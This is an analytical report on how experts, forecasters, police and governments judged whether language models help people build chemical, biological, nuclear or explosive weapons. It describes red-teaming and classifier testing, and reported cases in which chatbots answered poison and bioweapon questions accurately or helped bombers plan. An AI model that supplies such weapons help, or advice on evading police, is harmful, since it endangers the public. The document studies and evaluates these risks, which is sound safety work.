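Many people with experience of weapons work hold security clearances, and most engineers who build language models don't, so the two groups can't talk freely. Even checking a chatbot's answer is awkward, because a weapons scientist who confirms a correct guess about something secret discloses the secret.

RAND avoided the problem by using no classified information and selecting researchers without regard to security clearances. This made the results easier to publish, but it also meant the scorers couldn't compare the plans with secret records of what real programmes had tried.

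Financial interests can also bias experts' judgments. Anthropic hired Gryphon to test its models, and Gryphon later wrote the tasks for OpenAI's experiment. Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to do such tests because otherwise, he wrote, companies risked "marking their own homework". The bias could run in either direction. A consultancy that wants repeat business may hesitate to embarrass a client, but a biosecurity consultancy also gets more work when the danger looks large. Gryphon's findings did not flatter its clients' models.

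Complete independence from the companies would be hard to achieve. The companies build the models, so most people who understand the models well have worked for or with them. An outsider also needs a company's permission to test a model before release or with its safeguards off.

The information hazard also makes expert judgments hard for outsiders to check. Casagrande described his statement to the Senate forum as a high-level summary of what he could share publicly. He reported that models answered some critical questions correctly nearly every time, but did not say which questions. To check the claim, an outsider would need to see the questions and answers, then judge whether each answer is right, hard to find elsewhere, and important to an attacker. An expert could be right about the first point and wrong about the second. A good librarian might notice that a supposedly rare fact is in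 a standard textbook, but has no access to the material.

Amodei's claim that some of the knowledge needed to make a weapon isn't on Google or in textbooks needs checking. Senators could ask for a private briefing, but few of them could have checked the claim themselves.

### Attempts to bring the expertise together

To draw on more people's judgment, Gryphon worked with Anthropic in 2023 to hold a series of workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. It asked them which misuses of biology they considered dangerous and what missing knowledge was preventing each one. According to Casagrande, their answers extended well beyond weapons that infect people, to damage to ecosystems and the biotechnology industry and attempts to reconstruct passages removed from sensitive scientific documents. Anthropic could then train its models not to help with these.

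A small team tests only for the dangers it thinks of, and the workshops dealt with this weakness in Gryphon's own red-teaming. Asking about missing knowledge was also the right approach, because a model can give uplift only where something is missing. But Casagrande does not say how likely the experts thought each scenario was or how much they agreed. Since they were all biosecurity specialists, they may also have shared assumptions that a chemist, a detective or an AI researcher would have questioned.

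RAND's experts had the narrower job of scoring finished plans. Between two rounds of scoring, they held a structured discussion, known as a Delphi method, in which the person who had given a plan the lowest score spoke first and the person who had given it the highest spoke second. Starting with the extremes makes it harder for the majority to ignore a flaw that only one person has noticed.

Biologists scored only the biology of each plan and security specialists only the operations, so no scorer had to understand both. This can go wrong when one half depends on the other. One team with LLM A built its operation on mistaken biology. The biologists gave the plan 1.25 out of 9, the lowest biology score of all, while the security specialists gave it 4.5, the second-highest operations score among the twelve main teams. The low biology score brought the combined viability score down to 2.4, but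 it's hard to say what a good operations score means when the plan relies on biology that doesn't work.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows how a plan's score relates to its chance of working. A plan that scores 6 is presumably more likely to work than one that scores 3, but RAND could not test this by carrying out the plans.

The British Taskforce tried to join AI research to national security at the top. Its first advisory board had seven members:

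- Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, both AI researchers. Christiano used to run a safety team at OpenAI.
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security.
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who had chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners.
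- Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups and one of the prime minister's representatives for the AI Safety Summit.

The board let someone who knew how models worked put questions directly to someone who knew what hostile groups were doing. Few other bodies in 2023 allowed this. But an advisory board doesn't run tests, and the Taskforce's descriptions of the seven mention no virologist, chemist or weapons designer. Hogarth promised more members and signed up outside partners, including Mouton's team at RAND. These partnerships brought in useful experience but made the British assessment less independent of the American one.

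The United States went furthest in dealing with secrecy, but only for nuclear weapons and only after officials had first needed answers. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and it later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment. Because people who already knew the secrets tested the model, Anthropic did not have to learn them.

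Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public doesn't know whether Claude produced anything dangerous, or whether the testers compared it with a search engine or a textbook. The stated aim was to find out whether the model shared dangerous information, which is different from measuring uplift, or how much the model adds to what people could do without it.

The testing did lead to a tool that outsiders can partly assess. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level low enough to share, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones. Because the agency couldn't share its secrets and the company couldn't share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic,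 DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) put its accuracy at 96%.

That figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other mistakes, an overall error rate of 3.8% implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In real use, almost no prompts are harmful. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, about ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms. Anthropic did find false alarms in practice, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and it used a second step that reviews flagged conversations together to filter them out.

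Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and had led a cybersecurity partnership with the British Taskforce in 2023, called the project "security theater". The AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist, summarises her argument as saying that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets can't reveal any. Her argument holds for information that is itself secret, but it is weaker for combinations of public facts, which the Department of Energy objected to in the *Progressive* case. Only someone who knows the secret can tell how close a combination comes to it, and the NNSA's staff can't publish their assessment.

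### How formal elicitation works

When experts can't measure something, an official can at least collect their judgements in an orderly way. Formal elicitation has six steps:

1. Define the event. "A biological attack" won't do. Mouton and colleagues cite a database with 36 terrorist attacks that used a biological weapon in 50 years, or about 0.7 a year, with a median death toll of zero. (They give this as 0.0001% of all terrorist attacks, but 36 out of 209,706 is 0.017%.) An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a very different event and needs its own probability.
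2. Select a panel. Its members should cover all the relevant subjects between them and shouldn't all come from one institution or one side of the argument.
3. Collect probabilities. Each member writes down a number before hearing anyone else's, so that the most senior or confident person doesn't set the tone.
4. Share reasons. The members explain their numbers to each other, in person or in writing, and sometimes anonymously.
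5. Revise. Anyone whom an argument has persuaded changes their number, and the others keep theirs.
6. Combine the final numbers by a rule that the organisers chose beforehand.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a large 2022 forecasting tournament that recruited 170 people. Half were subject specialists and half were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate probability forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in groups of their own kind. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of specialists to debate and revise the forecasts again. At the end, the specialists and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about biological catastrophes. When people still differ after hearing each other's reasons, more discussion probably won't help, and officials should hear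 about the disagreement as well as the average forecast.

Agreement can look stronger than it is when reviewers see an estimate before making their own. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's estimate that the yearly risk might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and their own medians were 0.1% and 0.6%. But people tend to stay near a number they have just seen, so the reviewers' estimates might have been further from his if they had made them before reading his report.

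The record of such exercises doesn't inspire much confidence. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. That category could include anything from a nuclear explosion to a failed attempt that hurt nobody. He also notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions using similar models. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) used a Delphi study to gather experts' views. A summary of the work calls this type of assessment "fraught with uncertainty".

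It takes a long time to learn from experience whose forecasts of rare events are better. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a terrible epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, and then ten years pass without one. The first expert gave this outcome a 97% chance and the second gave it 86%. Someone who began by trusting them equally should now favour the first by only 53 to 47. It would take almost 250 years without such an epidemic to favour the first expert by 20 to 1. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, which resolve often enough to show who is good at them, and their skill may or may not carry over to rare events.

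### Five estimates and three averages

The last step looks like a formality, but it can change the message. Suppose that five experts put the chance of a serious attack in the coming year at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%. There are three common ways to combine these:

mean = (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 10) / 5 = 2.3%

median (the middle value) = 0.5%

geometric mean = (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 10)^(1/5) = 0.55%

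Both 2.3% and 0.5% correctly summarise the same five opinions, but a minister who hears 2.3% will expect such an attack about once in 43 years, while one who hears 0.5% will expect it about once in 200 years. The table shows the effect of changing one expert's answer.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.55% |
| The highest answer is 50% instead of 10% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 0.76% |
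| One of the lowest answers is 0.001% instead of 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.22% |
| The expert who said 10% stays at home | 0.43% | 0.3% | 0.27% |

If the minister thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct answer. It also makes sense for estimating expected deaths, which rise in proportion to the probability. But one expert's estimate accounts for 85% of the 2.3% mean, and that expert may be a crank or may be the only one of the five with first-hand knowledge of a weapons programme.

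The median protects against the crank because it ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, but it would ignore the insider for the same reason. The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by factors of ten, because an answer ten times too high shifts it as much as one ten times too low. However, if one expert answers "zero", the result is zero, whatever the other four think.

No formula can distinguish a crank from an insider, but examining their reasons might, so the fourth step matters more than the sixth. If the reasons must stay secret, the minister should at least see all five numbers.

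### What forecasters expected in 2025

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of this kind, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Its co-authors include Emily Soice, who had worked on the MIT classroom exercise. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had reached various abilities by early 2026.

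The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included more people qualified to judge than most studies. Of its 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most had doctorates. The table gives the median expert's estimates.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
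| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but companies protect their models against misuse and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows are probably the most useful to an official. The experts thought that two fairly ordinary policies would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, even if half of non-experts could do the laboratory work.

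The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A world in which half of all non-experts can make a live virus sounds far more dangerous than one in which a model has done well on a test, yet its median estimate is slightly lower, at 1.25% compared with 1.5%. The experts may have assumed that a model with such a test score would have other dangerous abilities too. The gap may also be noise, and the estimates are too rough to draw much from such a small difference.

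The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected that AI wouldn't match the best of five teams of virologists on it until after 2030. The researchers, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Evidently, neither knowing biology nor having a good forecasting record helped people predict how fast language models would improve.

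By the experts' own reasoning, this news should have raised their estimates a great deal. Someone whose overall estimate is 0.3%, and who would say 1.5% if AI passed the test, can't have thought a pass more than 20% likely, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI has passed, that person's estimate should rise to 1.5%.

A later panel's estimates showed no such rise. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute began planning it in August 2025, months after o3's result. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition was broader this time and included epidemics that cost $1 trillion. These weren't the same 68 people, and some may not have heard about the test. But people may also say that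 a test result would alarm them and then not change their estimates when it comes out.

The estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the second panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their definition covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't isolate the risk from weapons.

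Unlike most such surveys, this one included a question whose answer could later be checked. The panel predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks in the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before the results came out.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
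| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best. After years of doing it, they may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. However, only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

The virologists look better if one asks about uplift instead of success rates. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double it. The trial detected no increase at all, so the virologists were closer. They misjudged the novices more than they misjudged the models. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed.)

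Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was appropriate, given how few novices had finished and how little the trial could rule out. The estimates also moved much closer together, probably through both learning and conformity. The survey can't separate the two because people saw the results and the forecasts at the same time.

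The panel's median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7% when its members were asked to imagine a repeat of the experiment in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and only 5% without. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore only roughly doubled their estimate, which seems reasonable if skill is one of several obstacles. They didn't expect such a result soon, and predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that models have outpaced most forecasts on written tests, so these predictions may also turn out too low.

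### Grading a model that outscores the graders

Models have caught up with human experts on BioLP-Bench as well as on the Virology Capabilities Test. BioLP-Bench tests whether someone can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores of 38.4% for human experts, 45.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 44.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The experts had at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and hands-on laboratory experience, a much lower bar than a team of leading virologists. On another test in the same report, the models still trailed the experts by about 6 to 14 points. After consulting 21 experts in late 2025, NTI, an American security organisation, described language models as performing at expert level in biological domains.

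This is a problem for red-teaming and for studies like RAND's, because both rely on experts to judge what a model or its user has written. Graders with an answer key can mark answers they couldn't have produced, but an attack plan has no answer key, so they have to notice its flaws unaided.

The BioLP-Bench result suggests how many flaws a grader might miss. Suppose that of 100 written protocols, 10 are sound and 90 contain a fatal mistake. A grader who finds 38% of the mistakes and never rejects a sound protocol would reject about 35 and approve 65, of which only 10 would work. An official who heard that an expert had approved those 65 protocols would greatly overestimate how dangerous they were.

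Four graders would do better if they missed mistakes independently and each could veto a protocol. The probability that all four would miss a given mistake is 0.62^4, or about 15%. They would approve about 23 protocols, of which 10 would work. RAND's rule that the lowest scorer speaks first makes sense because a grader who has spotted a fatal mistake can then explain it to the other three. Graders with similar training will often miss the same things, so the true figure is somewhere between those for one grader and for four independent ones.

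When graders miss a model's mistakes, the model looks more dangerous than it is. Graders can also make a model look less dangerous than it is by rejecting an unfamiliar method that would have worked, and this becomes more likely as models surpass the people grading them. Officials therefore can't assume that expert grading errs on the side of caution.

A second model could help with the marking. It might well catch mistakes that people miss, but if the two models learned from similar texts, they may share errors. When a model's answer differs from a test's official one, somebody has to find out which is right, and for a difficult question that may require an experiment.

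The laboratory trials largely avoid the problem, because checking whether cells have grown doesn't require the checker to know more than the model. But such trials can responsibly use only harmless stand-ins for real weapons. Someone must still judge how closely a stand-in resembles the weapon, and the few people best able to do so have experience of weapons programmes and often can't explain their answer.

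## What police and intelligence reports showed about real attempts

Police and intelligence agencies see people who mean to hurt someone, while researchers have to study volunteers and harmless stand-ins. The agencies' reports are therefore the best evidence that would-be attackers use language models. They are much weaker evidence of uplift, because investigators can't rerun a plot to see how it would have gone without the chatbot.

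### The FBI's call with reporters

On 28 July 2023, three days after Amodei's Senate testimony, the FBI held a call with reporters, who could quote officials but not name them. Scripps News gives the fullest account of what a senior official said about weapons. He said criminals and terrorists were seeking AI's help to produce dangerous chemicals and biological substances more easily and make them more potent. When Scripps asked about explosives, he said a range of violent extremists and terrorists were using AI to look for ways to make them. He added, "There have been people who have successfully elicited recipes or instructions for creating explosives."

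"Successfully" here means that people got an answer from a model. The official didn't claim that the instructions worked or that anyone had followed them, and the published accounts of the call mention no suspect, model or number of cases. Some of these people may not have been extremists, since researchers and curious users were also trying to get forbidden answers out of chatbots that summer. On chemicals and biology, the official said only that people were looking for help.

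His one claim about uplift was that many of these threats now required fewer people, less expertise and less time. But "these threats" included scam emails and malicious software, on which the FBI had more evidence, so the claim may well have been right about cybercrime even if it was not right about bombs. An official told CyberScoop and other outlets that traditional crimes such as fraud were "where we've seen the largest part of the activity". Fox News reported that the bureau had found AI-generated websites infected with malware, some with more than a million followers.

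The FBI was also still learning how models might help people make weapons. According to Fox News, an official said the bureau was consulting companies and academics to understand what harmful outputs models could produce, and gave explosives as an example. The bureau may have had secret evidence that it couldn't share. A listener could conclude from its public statements that some people with bad intentions were asking chatbots about weapons, and that the safeguards sometimes failed. The three news reports describe the same call, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

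### Las Vegas, January 2025

Agencies kept warning about explosives. WIRED reported in January 2025 that US intelligence analysts had circulated memos over the previous year about extremists using AI to plan attacks, including on the power grid. It was fairly safe to predict that attackers would consult chatbots, because the FBI had said in 2023 that some already did. It was harder to predict whether this would make attacks more frequent or more deadly, and no one could tell from the case that made the memos newsworthy.

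On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and little damage to the hotel, according to The Express Tribune's *Generative AI Linked to Vegas Hotel Blast* (2025). Six days later, Sheriff Kevin McMahill told reporters there was "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025).

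Police said the bomber had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, where he could buy fireworks, whether they were legal in a neighbouring state, and how to buy a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer" and said this was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device.

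There is good evidence that Livelsberger used ChatGPT, but it is less clear how much it helped him. A search engine can also find a fireworks shop or a state law, and as a Special Forces soldier he presumably started with more relevant knowledge than most people. A list of his questions also doesn't show which answers he relied on.

The police also spoke while they were still reviewing a laptop, a phone and a watch (Michigan Public, 2025). ChatGPT's contribution would look negligible if the laptop showed that he had read the same facts on a website the day before, and much larger if it showed that he had searched without success for weeks before one useful chat.

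The limited damage doesn't establish whether the chatbot helped Livelsberger, who might have done more or less damage without it. Later accounts have also dropped the sheriff's qualifier, "that I'm aware of". By September 2026, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) was calling the explosion the "first known incident" of its kind and describing it and later cases as "canaries in the coal mine".

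### Palm Springs, May 2025

The explosion in the second case did far more damage. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured others and destroyed the clinic's building. In June, federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying Bartkus with explosive materials. The chatbot evidence comes from an FBI affidavit, which the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarises.

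The table combines that summary with details of the complaint from OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025). These are allegations that prosecutors had not yet had to prove.

| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Park makes the first of several online purchases of an explosive material, a month before OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 January 2025 | Bartkus uses an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions |
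| 25 January to 8 February | Park stays with Bartkus, and the two spend time "running experiments" |
| Days before 17 May | Park pays for a further shipment to Bartkus |
| 17 May | Bartkus bombs the clinic |

Bartkus's research bears more directly on building a bomb than most of the questions in Las Vegas. He did the research three days before the experiments began, so the answers could have shaped them. However, he had plenty of other help. He and his supplier had met in fringe online forums and tested explosives together in the desert, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Washington man supplied chemicals used in California fertility clinic bombing, authorities say*. He also had nearly four months between the chat and the attack to learn from his mistakes.

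Park's first purchase shows that he needed no chatbot to get the material, which is often harder than finding instructions, though it doesn't prove that he was planning an attack in 2022. According to the Justice Department, Akil Davis, who ran the FBI's Los Angeles office, said investigators still wanted to learn "what exactly caused the explosion". The charges concerned the material, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the FBI thought the bombing depended on the chatbot.

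Both cases also involve the chance of being caught, which the experiments with biology tasks don't measure. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from GovAI, describes two ways future AI could increase the risk. It could improve a plotter's technical skill or make the plotter harder to catch, either by giving advice on avoiding the police or by reducing the need to ask other people for help. Contact with other people gives the police a chance to notice a plot, and the report finds that the police foil a large fraction of bomb plots.

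In a hypothetical example, the police stop 60 of every 100 plots. If AI helped plotters hide so well that the police stopped only 40, the number of attempted attacks would rise from 40 to 60, a 50% increase, even though nobody had become better at making bombs. Livelsberger's question about the phone belongs to this second kind of help. Bartkus used a chatbot but still worked closely with another person, so the AI didn't replace the human contact that might have given him away.

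### Hundreds of questions about poisons and biological weapons

No comparable police case involving a chemical or biological weapon has become public in the United States. The closest case abroad may be in India, where authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 on suspicion of planning attacks with a toxin. Inc., citing the Indian Express, reported that officials had recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. It isn't clear what he asked or what ChatGPT answered, and a doctor starts with more knowledge than a novice.

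Most of what the public knows about such misuse comes from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which drew on current and former employees of AI companies and on outside researchers. According to Pearl's (2026) summary, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and it had answered some of them at a level a high school student could follow. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate".

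OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. It also said that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. The company banned the users but did not tell the authorities. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, OpenAI reports conversations to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm, and American law doesn't generally require it to report anything more. Users had asked chatbots from Anthropic, Google and xAI similar questions.

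The investigation is better evidence than the FBI's call because people outside OpenAI read the exchanges. It shows that a leading product's safeguards failed in real use, two years after the companies promised the White House to test for such risks. It also fits with warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI that newer models were becoming more useful to beginners. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Further testing might have justified the change, or the company might have wanted fewer refusals. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse so often that they hindered health researchers.

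"Hundreds" is hard to interpret. Pearl places the questions in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder counts them from that summer on, so the period could be three months or a year. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and if 900 out of 500 million asked, that would be fewer than two in a million, though one capable person could be enough for a disaster. Some of the 900 would be novelists, students, worried parents or people testing the safeguards. The total also leaves out anyone OpenAI didn't notice.

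Poisons and biological weapons should have had separate totals. An accurate answer about a poison might help someone commit a murder, but it is little evidence of help with the mass-casualty weapons that worried the White House. Even for those weapons, accuracy is only part of the question. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more than written instructions, including scientists it had recruited and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it killed 13 people when it released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

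Retelling can also make a question look like actual harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents that relies partly on AI-written summaries and, the OECD warns, doesn't represent its official views. The entry on the Journal's investigation, OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), classifies the event as an "incident" rather than a "hazard" because, it says, the chatbots directly or indirectly caused harm. None of the accounts of the investigation mentions anyone who was hurt. An official using the database to count cases of harm would include this one.

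### Why more cases need not mean more uplift

A chat log can prove that a suspect asked a question and got an answer. With the rest of the evidence, it may also show that the suspect acted on the answer, but even then it doesn't measure uplift.

The number of cases in which attackers used chatbots doesn't show whether chatbots help attackers, because it also depends on how popular chatbots are. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to build an explosive device and that 5% succeed, whether or not they use a chatbot. If 10% of them use one, the police will find chatbot records for about 5 of the 50 successful attackers. If 80% use one a few years later, the police will find records for about 40. Chatbot cases will have risen eightfold, although the number of successful attackers is still 50. Investigators would have found a similar rise in cases involving search engines as those became popular.

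It would help to know how many people succeed with a chatbot and how many succeed without one, but the comparison could mislead because people choose their own tools. Those who choose chatbots may be younger, more isolated or more impatient than those who don't. Random assignment removes this problem in a trial, but it isn't possible for real attempts.

A single case could still be informative if it allowed a comparison between a person's attempts before and after using a model. The most useful case would be one in which someone failed for months, asked a model what was wrong, changed one thing on its advice and then succeeded. An investigator could search online for the same problem to see whether the advice was easy to find elsewhere.

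In Nigeria, members of the extremist group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles so that they could jump, then practised a great deal and used them in an attack. Pearl points out that a good book on motorcycling would probably have helped too. Breaking Defense cites a study which found that the group also used AI to plan attacks, design explosive devices and fix problems with weapons. A model might be more useful than a manual for fixing problems, since it can respond to a description of what went wrong.

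Neves, a research manager at Moonshot, which works against violent extremism, told DW that much of the discussion was about whether AI gives people information they couldn't otherwise obtain, the same question officials asked in 2023. Her colleague Klein said there wasn't necessarily evidence that AI was creating more terrorists. Klein was talking about whether AI causes people to become terrorists, so her remark doesn't settle whether it helps existing terrorists build weapons.

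### The cases that investigators don't see

Most failed attempts leave no record. Someone who asks a chatbot for instructions, gets a wrong answer and gives up will probably never come to the attention of the police. Suppose 100 people try with a chatbot and 100 without, and 10 of the chatbot users and 15 of the others get far enough for the police to notice. The chatbot would have cut serious attempts by a third, perhaps by misleading people, but the police would have 10 files in which it appeared to have helped.

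Case files can also understate how often attackers use models. If a model helps people avoid attention, its most successful users are the least likely to appear in any file. A suspect may also have deleted the chats, or run an open-source model on a computer that the police never found. Investigators can usually examine only the devices they seize and the accounts they know about. The cases in which they find chatbot records therefore give only a minimum for how often attackers use models.

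Chatbot safeguards also affect the record. DW cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which chatbots refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, knives or getting firearms. Someone who is refused may use a search engine instead, and will then look to the police like someone who never used AI.

AI companies see many more conversations than the police do, but they choose what to disclose. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, about eight months later. Sam Altman later apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. The attacker used guns, so the case is not evidence about CBRN weapons, but it shows that a company can know about a worrying user without the police knowing.

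OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) described the company's approach to violent users but, according to Futurism, did not mention Tumbler Ridge. At the end of October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so the public can't tell whether any of the referrals concerned explosives, poisons or pathogens. A future increase could mean that more users are dangerous, that OpenAI has become better at spotting them, or that it now refers cases it would once have ignored.

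A legal duty to report can produce exact figures. US law requires online companies to report child abuse material once they know about it, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. There is no such figure for weapons. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including those involving CBRN threats, within seven days, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

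Mandatory reports would give officials a more consistent count of dangerous requests and failed safeguards. Investigators could learn about uplift from these reports only if they also found out what the users did next, including those who gave up.

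## What the official assessments concluded

American and British official bodies published a series of judgements about AI and weapons between September 2023 and June 2024, before most of this evidence existed. They generally expected AI to make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, but their main conclusions did not include an estimate of how much easier.

### The State Department's advisers

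The State Department's International Security Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, finished its report in October 2023. The department had assigned the subject in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The board had to consider what AI and related technologies meant for arms control as a whole, so language models were only part of the topic.

The board wrote that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development", Nextgov reported. It also expected AI to speed up work on new weapons by reducing the research needed to find candidates. That sounds more like a design tool searching for harmful molecules or organisms than a chatbot explaining a procedure to a beginner, so citing the board's statement as a finding about ChatGPT would overstate what it wrote.

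The board also called the risks and their timing "uncertain", and said the government had no consensus on how to approach them. "Likely" and "uncertain" are compatible if the board was fairly sure that barriers would fall but unsure how far or when. The board's sentence would be true whether a barrier fell by 1% or by 90%, so it is hard to prove wrong and little help to someone deciding how much to spend on the problem.

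On nuclear weapons, the board was mostly optimistic. It thought AI could help the United States notice a foreign weapons programme early, by picking up subtle signs that a country's capability or intentions were changing. It advised the State Department to work with the intelligence agencies on this. The board's main nuclear finding was therefore about detection, which is one side of the race between hiding a programme and finding it that Allison and Herzog later modelled. Nextgov's account includes no judgement on whether AI would shorten breakout time.

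The board's other advice was mainly about states and companies. It asked which software and technology belonged on the US Munitions List, which is used to control arms exports, and pointed out that hostile countries could get around export controls by renting cloud computing power. It also wanted closer work with biotechnology companies and allies. Export controls may slow a government down, but they do little to stop individuals who already have access to a chatbot.

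### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day before the date on the board's covering letter. He ordered work to "better understand and mitigate" the risk of AI being misused to help make weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons" (Federal Register, 2023). He didn't claim that language models had already helped anyone make one. The dates below are the order's deadlines, counted from the day he signed it.

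| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 90 days (28 January 2024) | The Commerce Department makes developers of the most powerful models report on them, including any tests of whether the models make biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use |
| 120 days (27 February 2024) | The Defense Department signs a contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of AI and biosecurity |
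| 180 days (27 April 2024) | DHS reports to the president on AI and CBRN threats, and the White House science office sets up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA |
| 270 days (26 July 2024) | The Energy Department develops a plan for tools to test models for dangerous output, and a council of federal data officers writes guidelines for checking whether government data could help someone make CBRN weapons |

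Companies had to start reporting three months before DHS was due to say how serious the risk was. Biden ordered the precaution and the research at the same time, which is reasonable under uncertainty as long as nobody later cites the precaution as evidence of the risk.

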